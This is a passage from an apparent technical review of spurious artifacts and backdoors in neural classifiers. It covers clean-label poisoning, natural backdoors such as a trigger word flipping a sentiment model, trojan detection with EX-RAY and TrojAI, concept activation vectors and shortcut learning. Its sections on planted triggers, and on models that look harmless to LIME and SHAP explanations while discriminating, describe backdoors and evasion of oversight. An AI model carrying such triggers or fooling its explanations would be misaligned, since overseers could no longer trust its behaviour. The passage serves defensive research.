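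They justify the assumption by arguing that an effective trigger takes the margin from low to high, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. This does not establish at what number of examples the rise occurs, or that no natural feature produces a faster one. The experiments make the assumption plausible for the tested triggers, but a dataset with an exceptionally strong natural feature could still violate it.

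### Triggers on correctly labelled images

In a clean-label backdoor attack, such as the cats in hats, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This removes the most obvious sign of an attack, because someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested four attacks with changed labels and four with correct ones, known as clean-label attacks. In two of the clean-label attacks, the marked images also had adversarial distortions, pixel changes calculated to mislead a network. They measured how many images with the trigger each network still classified correctly, first without a defence and then after retraining without the images that a detection method had flagged. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 86–87% before a defence was applied.

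| Labels of the marked images | Poisoning rate | No defence | After spectral signatures | After the strength-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Changed | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Changed | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Changed | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| Correct, with distortions | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct, with distortions | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
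| Correct, no distortions | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Correct, no distortions | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The column without a defence supports the claim that a pattern has less influence when the labels are correct. At a rate of 5%, changing the labels reduced accuracy on triggered images to 11–13%, whereas with correct labels and no distortions it fell only to 71.7%. At 10%, however, accuracy with correct labels and no distortions was 52.1%, so a pattern that always appeared with correct labels can still reduce accuracy considerably.

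The results for spectral signatures are harder to reconcile with those of Anders and colleagues. Their experiment suggests that the method should work best when an attack changes the labels, but it barely helped in three of the four attacks that did so, and it helped much more when the labels were correct. Anders and colleagues measured AUC, which describes how the images are ranked, while the other study measured accuracy after retraining, which also depends on how many images the defender deletes. The studies also used different networks, triggers and numbers of marked images. The method may have worked well on distorted images because distortion makes the object less useful to the network and leaves the trigger as the main evidence, much as in a relabelled image. That would not explain its partial success on undistorted images. The near-chance AUC of Anders and colleagues is therefore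 best read as a result about their network and patch, not as a rule about correctly labelled artifacts.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Anders and colleagues produced their "natural" artifact by adding a patch to airplane images and keeping the labels. An attacker mounting a clean-label attack could have made the same dataset. The experiment therefore compared changed labels with correct ones, and the reason for adding the patch would not have affected the result.

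The two cases still differ in intent, because an attacker adds the trigger to control the network's predictions, while nobody added the grey border for that purpose. But intent can't be seen in an image, and for anyone repairing a dataset, it matters more whether the marked images contain core features. Deleting a frog image labelled "airplane" loses nothing useful, but deleting every mountain bike image with a border also discards good pictures of mountain bikes.

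### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some researchers define backdoors without requiring that anyone intended them or tampered with the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a network as having a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but some fixed transformation makes it give a chosen wrong answer on most inputs, even though a person would still classify the transformed inputs as before.

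"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" examined 56 normally trained models from the internet: 40 for images, 14 for language and two for program code. The study used optimisation to search each clean model for transformations that would fool it, of the same kinds as those used in 20 known attacks. It found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the design that Anders and colleagues used for their catalogue, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. In a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed 90% of the classifications.

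Three existing scanners, built to detect planted triggers, found 24, 53 and 65 backdoors in the same models. All were patches, whereas Tao and colleagues also searched for colour filters, faint overlays and other changes to the whole image. Much of the difference between their count and the scanners' counts therefore comes from searching for more kinds of trigger.

The total of 315 also depends on how much change to the image is allowed. One kind of transformation replaces about half the picture with part of an image from another class. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising. A person shown half a cat and half an airplane might also answer "airplane". The researchers could not ask people about every image, so they limited the size of the change, and for this kind of trigger the limit was loose.

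To look for the cause, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, where random guessing would give 10%. They conclude that the main cause is the dataset, and suspect that the networks all learn similar spurious details from it. This result fits that explanation, but networks trained on the same photographs will also share many core features, which a trigger could exploit.

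A natural backdoor in this sense differs from a natural artifact such as the grey border, which people can find in the training photographs. An optimised patch may not resemble anything in those photographs, even if it works by imitating features the network learned from them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) explicitly links natural backdoors to shortcuts in models that process program code. It traces the backdoors to particular tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides code) that the models rely on too heavily after training on clean but biased data.

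*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also defines backdoors by behaviour alone, and asks how hard it is to decide whether a network has one. For a network $N$, a region $I$ of the image and a target class $j$, the question is whether

$$\exists\,\tau\ \ \forall\,x\in A:\quad \arg\max_{j'} N\big(x[I \mapsto \tau]\big)_{j'} = j,$$

that is, whether some patch $\tau$, written over the region $I$, forces the answer $j$ for every input $x$ in an allowed set $A$. For networks built from a common type of unit called ReLU, the paper proves that the problem is complete for a class known as $\Sigma_2^P$. Computer scientists believe such problems to be harder than the better-known NP-complete ones, where checking a proposed solution is easy. Here, even checking a single patch means ruling out every input on which it might fail. The theorem concerns the worst case, and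 scanners can still find many backdoors by testing candidate patches on a sample of images. But a scanner that finds nothing has not shown that a network is free of them.

### Attempts to tell the two apart

If a scanner reports a trigger, its user needs to know whether someone planted it. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives two main reasons. A scanner that reports natural features as backdoors will flag many harmless models. The remedies also differ, because a model with a planted backdoor is malicious, while a natural trigger may mean that the dataset needs more varied images or that two classes look alike. For example, a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made one clean ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird.

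EX-RAY starts from a trigger that a scanner has found, which turns images of class $V$ into class $T$. It looks for the smallest set of neurons in a late layer whose activations distinguish the two classes. Swapping these activations between images of $V$ and $T$ must reverse the network's answers in both directions. The result is a mask $M_1$ with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A second mask, $M_2$, comes from comparing images of $V$ with the same images after the trigger has been added. EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

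$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \, \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A beak passes this test because beaks are among the things that distinguish juncos from hummingbirds. A purple polygon on a traffic sign should fail it. If the overlap is too small, a further check tests whether each mask can do the other's job.

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One set contained 552 clean models and 276 with planted polygon triggers. The scanner alone detected 254 of the 276 but also flagged 218 clean models. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 19 and the correct detections to 198. Across all the sets, it removed 78–100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. Natural and planted triggers therefore differ enough in practice for a test to be useful,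 though a user who mainly fears an attack may not accept missing that many backdoors.

EX-RAY can also classify an artifact as natural, because it compares a trigger with whatever distinguishes the classes in a small sample of clean images. If the mountain-bike images in that sample had grey borders, the border could count as a distinguishing feature, and the test would label it natural. That label would be correct, since nobody planted the border, but the border would still be spurious.

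By early 2026 the distinction between natural and planted trojans was still not settled. In the summary of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. A later chapter draws a firmer distinction. Its researchers optimised patches against clean and backdoored networks that recognise traffic signs. Some of the most successful patches against the backdoored networks were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, the two groups of networks were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on a sign, the form closest to the planted triggers, succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

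Tao and colleagues achieved 93.82% with one patch on VGG-16, so this gap is not universal. The traffic-sign networks had some protection against adversarial distortions, and the patches had to match the planted triggers in size and position. A trigger's reliability is therefore evidence about whether it was planted, but not proof.

Learning speed may not distinguish natural artifacts from planted backdoors either, because a grey border may be just as easy to learn as a planted square. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), networks tend to learn backdoors early in training and by a simpler path than the rest of the task. Its proposed defence adds a side branch to the network to learn the trigger, then removes the branch.

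Reese and colleagues also describe a case in which the deliberate act comes after training. Suppose a network learns to classify buildings in aerial photographs, and many of the schools in its training images have a soccer field. Nobody has tampered with the data, and every label is correct. An adversary who knew of the association could build a soccer field on a military base so that the network would classify the base as a school.

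## What it means for a model to rely on an artifact

A network relies on an artifact if its output changes because the artifact is present or absent. Researchers often confuse this with two other claims: that the artifact is present in the training images, and that the network represents it, meaning that its activations differ systematically between images with the artifact and images without it. For example, many schools in the training images had soccer fields, but that does not show that the network relies on them. Building a soccer field on a military base would fool the network only if its answers depended on soccer fields.

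A network must represent an artifact in its activations to rely on it, but it can also represent one without relying on it. In their watermark study, Bykov and colleagues tested the units in the layer just before the class outputs, and the outputs themselves. They scored each unit by $d = \max(A, 1-A)$, where $A$ is the probability that a watermarked image activates the unit more than a clean one does. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had several units with $d$ above 0.95. Such a unit clearly represents Chinese characters, but its effect on the prediction depends on the weights that connect it to the classes.

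### Coloured digits

The coloured-digit experiment by Anders and colleagues shows how weakly an artifact's presence in the training data can predict a model's reliance on it. In each of the experiment's ten versions, 20% of the training images of one digit had a colour that no other digit had, so the colour always identified the digit. A network that ignored colour should have been just as accurate when the researchers coloured every test image.

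The networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 all fell below 30% accuracy, some to about 10%, and mostly predicted the digit paired with the colour in training. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, if at all, even though the share of coloured images, the network design and the training procedure were the same. Counting artifacts in a dataset is therefore not enough to tell whether a network uses them. The experiment does not explain the differences between the networks, because the digit and the colour changed together and each version had only one network.

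The network for 2 still lost some accuracy on coloured images, but its mistakes did not favour "2". The unfamiliar colour seems to have disrupted its classification without pushing it towards any particular digit. So a fall in accuracy can overstate reliance unless the researcher also checks which wrong answers the network gives.

Newer models also differ in how much they rely on an artifact that is equally present. In the watermark test of *SwordBench*, where each class has its own word as a watermark, CLIP and SigLIP lost a good deal of accuracy when a picture carried another class's word, while DINOv2 lost hardly any. *SwordBench* hypothesizes that CLIP and SigLIP respond to written words because they learned from images paired with text, whereas DINOv2 learned from images alone. If so, part of the effect comes from reading a word such as "church" and not from a link learned in the watermarked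 images. An insertion test can't separate these two sources because it measures only how a model responds to a pattern.

### Inserting and removing an artifact

In an insertion test, the experimenter adds the artifact to images of other classes and measures how the predictions change. The experimenter can report this change as the drop in overall accuracy or as the rise in predictions of the class linked to the artifact, and the two figures can differ a good deal.

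Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, laid a transparent Chinese watermark over the centre of every ImageNet validation image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.56 percentage points, from almost nothing, but this increase is too small to account for most of the lost accuracy. The characters may also have hidden parts of the objects or raised the probability of some of the other classes that the network links to Chinese text.

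One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy, and its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. But on real cartons, the watermark raised the model's accuracy by 12 points. The watermark seems to have helped CLIP recognise a box as a carton without making other objects look like cartons. An insertion test that leaves out the artifact's own class would not detect this kind of reliance.

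In a removal test, the experimenter instead deletes the artifact from images that have it. ImageNet happens to contain such a test for cartons. Many of the training images have a central watermark, but none of the 50 validation images do, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those correctly. Inserting the watermark raised this figure by 40 percentage points, so the missing watermark is a likelier explanation for the low accuracy than cartons being hard to recognise.

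Removing an artifact may not reveal that a model relies on it if the image contains enough other evidence. If someone crops the border from a mountain-bike photograph, the network may still classify it correctly from the bicycle, even if the same border would mislead it on a picture of a teapot. Removal also requires replacement pixels, because an opaque watermark destroys what was underneath, and a blurred or grey patch may itself affect the output. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly on large modern image models.

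Both tests also require someone to name the artifact beforehand. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of edits covers only some of them. A network that is unaffected by an inserted border may still depend on a watermark nobody has noticed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that passing a test for a known shortcut does not show that a model uses meaningful features.

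### The share of an attribution map

Attribution maps allow a measurement without editing any image. If $M$ is the set of pixels that the artifact covers and $R_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, the artifact's share of the class score is

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}.$$

A share of 0.3 means the attribution method assigned 30% of the score to the artifact. This share is hard to interpret when large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel in the denominator. It is also biased toward large artifacts, since a border has more pixels than a small watermark. Hinns and Martens avoid this by averaging the attribution over the pixels of each named region, such as "mane" or "watermark", and ranking the regions.

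The main weakness is that the share describes how a method divided up one score on one image. It does not show what the network would have predicted without the artifact, or whether adding the artifact to a picture of something else would change the prediction.

### Concept activation vectors

Some artifacts have no fixed set of pixels to insert or outline. A mannequin's head can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to describe such patterns by a direction among a layer's activations, which they named a concept activation vector (CAV). It takes three steps:

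1. Collect one set of images with the pattern and another without it. Kim and colleagues did some of their experiments with only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Pass both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary it finds, scaled to length 1.

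To measure sensitivity, Kim and colleagues compute how fast the score $h_k$ for class $k$ rises as the activations $a$ of an image move a tiny distance along the CAV:

$$S_k(a) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v.$$

They then report the fraction of the class's images for which this number is positive. The fraction doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a pattern that raises every score by a negligible amount gets the maximum of 1.

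Anders and colleagues define sensitivity as the average change in output when the artifact is added. Let $X^-$ be a set of examples without the artifact, $f$ the network's output, and $h$ a function that adds the artifact. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \big\| f(h(x)) - f(x) \big\|.$$

The function $h$ can paste a watermark onto an image, or it can act on activations with the help of a CAV:

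$$h(x) = x + v\,\big(v \cdot (z - x)\big),$$

where $z$ is the mean activation of examples that have the artifact. This moves $x$ along $v$ until it is level with those examples and leaves every other direction alone.

Suppose for simplicity that the output is just a weighted sum of the activations, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The sensitivity then becomes

$$S = |w \cdot v| \;\times\; \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} |v \cdot (z - x)|.$$

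The average on the right measures how far apart examples with and without the artifact lie along the CAV, so it describes how the network represents the artifact. The factor $|w \cdot v|$ measures how strongly the output responds to that direction. If this factor is zero, the network represents the artifact but does not use it. The later layers of a real network are not linear, so the response can vary from image to image, but the sensitivity still depends on both quantities.

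A large $S$ can also reflect a general disruption of the model's output, because the formula counts any change, whichever class it favors. Moving activations along a CAV, unlike pasting a watermark onto a photograph, tests the intended artifact only if the CAV captured it.

### Insertion tests on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues applied the insertion test to several artifacts from their ImageNet catalogue, using 100 of the 1,000 classes. For each artifact, they fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 for ten epochs on unmodified images and then added the artifact to every validation image. They used these networks as the uncorrected baseline when they tried to remove the reliance.

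The puzzle cuts made accuracy collapse, although it is debatable whether "jigsaw puzzle" is a wrong answer for such pictures. The Hanzi watermark from "carton" clearly lowered accuracy. A copied mannequin head had a smaller effect, and the Alibaba watermark and the rounded corners from "stole" made little difference. The corners appear in only a few training images and cover few pixels, so the network had little chance to learn them.

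The researchers were surprised that the watermark in the bottom left corner of "garbage truck" images reduced accuracy only slightly when inserted into other pictures, even though it had received high attribution. They suggest that cropping during training may explain the weak effect of the Alibaba watermark. Cropping is a poor explanation for the "garbage truck" result, because a watermark that had been cropped away could not have received attribution.

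They tested the effect of the grey border from "mountain bike" by adding its CAV to the activations, not by pasting the border onto other photographs. The uncorrected network then lost much of its accuracy. The same method produced a large loss for the mannequin head, whereas pasting a head into the picture had a small effect.

### Why the measures disagree

An artifact can stand out in a heatmap yet have little effect on accuracy, partly because attribution concerns a class's score, while accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score. Suppose the garbage-truck watermark adds 3 points to the score for "garbage truck". On a picture of a truck with a total score of 12, the watermark accounts for a quarter of the score and stands out in the heatmap. On a picture of a teapot, "teapot" might score 15 and "garbage truck" 2. Adding the watermark raises the "garbage truck" score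 to 5, but the network still predicts "teapot".

The watermark might also help the model recognize a truck only when one is visible, much as the Chinese characters helped CLIP with real cartons. Or the pasted copy might differ too much from the originals. The reported results do not distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the class scores before and after insertion would show whether the watermark had a small effect on other pictures or none.

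Hinns and Martens varied the strength of a shortcut to see when different measures would detect it. They trained small networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. For each network, they ranked the watermark's average attribution against that of eleven other regions, such as the eyes and hooves. They also compared accuracy on clean test pictures with accuracy when the zebra pictures had watermarks.

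The watermark stood out in the attributions once about 15% of the training images of zebras had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%. Beyond that, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%. At 50%, the network labeled every image with a watermark "zebra" and every image without one "horse", so it misclassified all zebras without a watermark.

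The attributions therefore showed the problem earlier, but were a poor guide to how serious it had become. This is partly because they were ranked, and a region in first place cannot rise further however much it dominates. The accuracy test was also less likely to detect reliance at low proportions, because the model could still recognize a zebra without a watermark by its stripes. Adding watermarks to images of horses might have revealed the reliance sooner, because the watermark and the animal would then have been evidence for different classes.

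### Whether a CAV has captured the artifact

Testing a network by adding a CAV to its activations may be circular. The test shows that the network responds to the direction the linear classifier found, but the experimenter has only assumed that this direction represents the border or the mannequin head. The problem is worse when a correction uses the same CAV, because the corrected network may stop responding to that direction but still respond to the real artifact.

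Anders and colleagues acknowledge this and answer it in two steps. They first check that adding the CAV specifically favours the artifact's class. In their skin-lesion network, adding the CAV for coloured band-aids at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. It raised the average probability of "melanocytic nevus", the benign class in which the band-aids appear, from 0.51 to 0.94. Adding the input-layer CAV lowered both probabilities, with that of "melanocytic nevus" falling to 0.00, so it only disrupted the network's predictions.

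This step does not identify the feature, because a CAV for the mole itself would also favour "melanocytic nevus". To find the feature, the researchers cut the network off at the chosen layer, attach the linear classifier that produced the CAV, and compute attribution maps for its output, which show the pixels the CAV responds to. For the late-layer CAV in the skin-lesion network, these were mainly the band-aids. In the coloured-digit experiment, the CAV for blue responded mostly to the red and green channels, which is correct because turning a white digit blue means removing its red and green.

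Adding the mannequin-head CAV at an intermediate layer raised the average normalised score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53 and lowered that of the correct classes from 0.91 to 0.48. But the map for this CAV covered the stole as well as the head, so some of the rise probably came from the stole itself, which is a core feature. At a later layer, where the CAV responded almost exclusively to the head, adding it did not raise "stole" above the correct classes on average. This fits the small effect of pasting in a head, and suggests that the intermediate-layer scores overstate the network's reliance on mannequins.

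The choice of example images can also make a precise CAV impossible. The rounded corners on "stole" pictures always come with the same blue stole, so a classifier can separate these pictures from the rest by the stole as well as by the corners. In a set of face photographs, the CAV for men's shirt collars also responded to uncovered ears, and in one picture of a woman it seems to have responded to the shape of long hair as if it were a collar.

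Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images will produce a CAV. They train each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and reject it unless the resulting scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but a CAV that had captured the blue stole instead of the corners could easily pass. They also sort new images by how closely their activations align with the CAV and look at the top of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the first three were pinstripes. Sorting stole images this way could reveal a preference for blue fabric without an attribution map.

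Some of the lost accuracy could also come from the size of the added signal. Anders and colleagues mixed the original activations and the CAV in equal parts, which weakens everything else the layer had computed about the image. Adding a random direction in the same proportion would be a useful control. They did try random directions on the coloured digits, but in a test of their correction method, where these directions made the network much less accurate.

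### Manipulated attribution maps

Checking a CAV with attribution maps makes the result depend on the maps, which can change while the network's classification stays the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports that small, calculated changes to images altered the maps of VGG-16 and other networks. The classifications stayed the same, and confidence hardly changed.

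*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the geometry of the score in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The score is like a surface made of flat facets. Crossing from one facet to the next barely changes the score but can abruptly change its slope, and many attribution methods are based on the slope.

This objection to the ImageNet findings is weaker than it may seem. Nobody calculated distortions for the photographs of mountain bikes, and the high attributions fell on the border in a whole group of them. An accident of geometry in one image would not produce such a regular pattern. Still, maps can mislead without any manipulation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared trained networks with copies whose layers had been given random weights. With some attribution methods, the map kept part of its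 structure even when every layer was random. The networks also did not necessarily perform similar computations on images with similar maps.

The objection is stronger when someone has a reason to make a network look good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work in which a model discriminated on real data but appeared harmless when explained with LIME and SHAP, two methods that test a model on altered inputs. The model could behave differently on those inputs because they did not resemble real data. The proposed remedy is to test only on realistic inputs.

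Training can also make a heatmap misleading without any intent to deceive. Some correction methods penalise a network for placing attribution on an artifact. Anders and colleagues object that training can reduce this penalty by changing the network's heatmaps without changing its predictions. The heatmap would then no longer highlight a watermark, but pasting that watermark onto a picture of a teapot could still change the network's prediction.

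## Why an easy artifact can outweigh a better cue

A classifier can learn to rely on an artifact even when the object in the picture is enough to label every training image correctly. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a probability. They train it on points in a plane. Classes A and B differ in height, so training produces a horizontal line that separates them.

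The researchers then shift some of the class A points to the right, to represent an artifact that only class A has. Height still separates the classes perfectly, but after 25 passes over the data the line is tilted. Although every training point is still on the correct side, the classifier's answer now depends partly on horizontal position, so a class B point shifted far enough to the right would be classified as A.

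The line tilts because training keeps adjusting the weights even after the examples are classified correctly. For an example with score $f$ and label $y = \pm 1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, which keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side. Using the artifact is a second way to move the score. Anders and colleagues also penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours using both the cue and the artifact, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1.

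### The first training step

An invented example shows how a weak clue can gain a large influence. Suppose classes A ($y = +1$) and B ($y = -1$) are equally common and a core feature always equals the label. A border appears on 25% of class A images and on no class B images. Each border pixel is 1 if the border is present and 0 otherwise. Guessing "A" for every image with a border and "B" for the rest would be right for all of class B and a quarter of class A, or 62.5% of the images.

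All the weights start at zero. One gradient step of size $s$ on the logistic loss then gives input $x_j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{s}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_j\,].$$

For the core feature, $y x_j$ is always 1, so its weight is $0.5s$. For a border pixel, $y x_j$ is 1 in an eighth of all images and 0 in the others, so the weight is $0.0625s$. One border pixel therefore counts for much less than the core feature. But the pixels appear together and their effects add up. Eight of them move the score as much as the core feature does, and 80 move it ten times as much. With 80 border pixels, the scores after one step are:

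| Image | From the core feature | From the border | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no border | $+0.5s$ | $0$ | $+0.5s$ |
| A, border | $+0.5s$ | $+5s$ | $+5.5s$ |
| B, no border | $-0.5s$ | $0$ | $-0.5s$ |
| B, border (never in training) | $-0.5s$ | $+5s$ | $+4.5s$ |

The classifier already labels every training image correctly, yet it would label a class B image "A" if someone added a border.

This illustration covers only the first training step, and the balance between the two features can change as training continues. It also favours the border by giving the core feature a single input. A border one pixel wide around a 224 × 224 image has 892 pixels, while a bicycle that fills a quarter of the picture covers more than 12,000. However, bicycle pixels vary from photograph to photograph, so their effects add up less consistently.

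### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish predictivity from availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input and use it. In this example, the core feature has a predictivity of 1 and the border only 0.625, but the border is more available because it occupies more of the input.

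"Availability" would explain nothing if it were just another word for whatever models prefer. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by deciding in advance what should make a feature easier to extract, building datasets accordingly and then checking which feature the models use. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Both values follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

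$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\tfrac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right).$$

A predictivity of 0.9, for instance, requires $\mu_i = 1.28$. The model does not receive the two values themselves, but a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification. Raising $\alpha$ has the same effect as copying a feature into more pixels or increasing its contrast. A second manipulation, nesting, passes a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers before it enters the mixture. Each added layer increases the processing a model needs to recover the feature.

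After training, the researchers test the model on 900 points that cover the combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ evenly, including many where the two features disagree. The model's reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer for point $i$, coded as 1 or 0, and $n$ is the number of points. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is then

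$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The subtraction removes any statistically justified use of the shortcut. With the covariance of 0.6 used in these experiments, if the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight.

Hermann and colleagues found that a feature's availability can override its predictivity. They held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on the feature with the higher amplification. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and in one example the bias toward the shortcut reached 0.53.

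The bias also depended on the network. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and predictivity was 0.85. Networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones, and a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to cause a bias. As expected, when both features had the same amplification, networks relied more on a shortcut in plain form than on a core feature nested under several layers.

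Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models. This is compatible with the border example, which uses logistic regression, a linear model, because that example covers only one training step. Hermann and colleagues trained their models for 100 passes with squared error as the loss. A linear model that fully minimises squared error makes the same predictions however its features are scaled, because a feature ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. Scale can still matter early in training or with another loss.

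### Size, colour and position in images

To test amplification in pictures, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in each image. The circle's colour represented the value of the shortcut feature, and the square's colour represented the value of the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with circles of one to five times the base size. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the bias towards the circle grew with its relative size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, a bias towards the circle remained even when it was less predictive.

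Wolff and Wolff (2022) had already found the same effect of size with a wider range of features in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They made each class by pairing two of ten simple features, such as a coloured circle and a plus sign. They trained ResNet-18 on these classes, then tested it on images that paired features from different classes. The network tended to predict the class whose feature covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed its preferences. When features were the same size, it showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture. Its preference for a feature was weaker when the feature's hue varied more or when the feature appeared in fewer images of its class.

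A small feature can dominate if it is consistent enough. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, with a position and colour fixed for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 15.56% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. Changing three pixels reduced this to 9.74%, about the same as guessing. Larger networks did no better, and accuracy stayed between 14% and 22% for networks with 0.37 million to 146 million weights. Fixing only the pixel's position made a stronger shortcut than fixing only its colour.

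The effect of position is a little surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. But these networks usually pad the edge of the image with zeros, and *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that they learn absolute position from this padding. VGG-16 can also use position more directly, since its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each region of the picture.

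### Natural photographs

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. The optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The results were similar when the network had to predict the label "attractive" for photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the other feature.

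The network used the background more than it should have. To find out which property of the background made it so available, the researchers altered the images while keeping the predictivities fixed. They enlarged the birds, deleted patches of the background, removed its colour, blurred it or added noise to it, and trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. In general, the less clear the background was, the more the networks relied on the bird. The same was true of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained.

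Enlarging the bird is the least informative of these changes, because it both makes the bird easier to see and hides some of the background. Noise and blur leave the bird untouched but make the background harder to recognise. This may reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability, because a blurred lake might be hard for anyone to tell from a field.

### Differences between network designs

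Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares them with vision transformers and plain fully connected networks by measuring how far accuracy falls when the shortcut no longer helps. Accuracy fell most for vision transformers and least for convolutional networks. This ranking may not hold for every kind of shortcut, since the one-pixel changes misled both convolutional networks and transformers.

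Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adopts the distinction between predictivity and availability but notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define availability. Paren measures a feature's difficulty by the length of a string of bits. About half of the bits matter, and the feature depends on whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The model has to discover which bits matter, which gets harder as the string gets longer. Transformers coped better than fully connected networks with unreliable features but were more sensitive to length. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

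One of Paren's experiments, which resembles the border example, combines five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one harder feature that is always right. A majority vote of the easy features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both designs learned a reliable 16-bit feature when it was the only one. When easy features of four or six bits were also present, both designs had difficulty using the reliable feature once it had ten bits or more.

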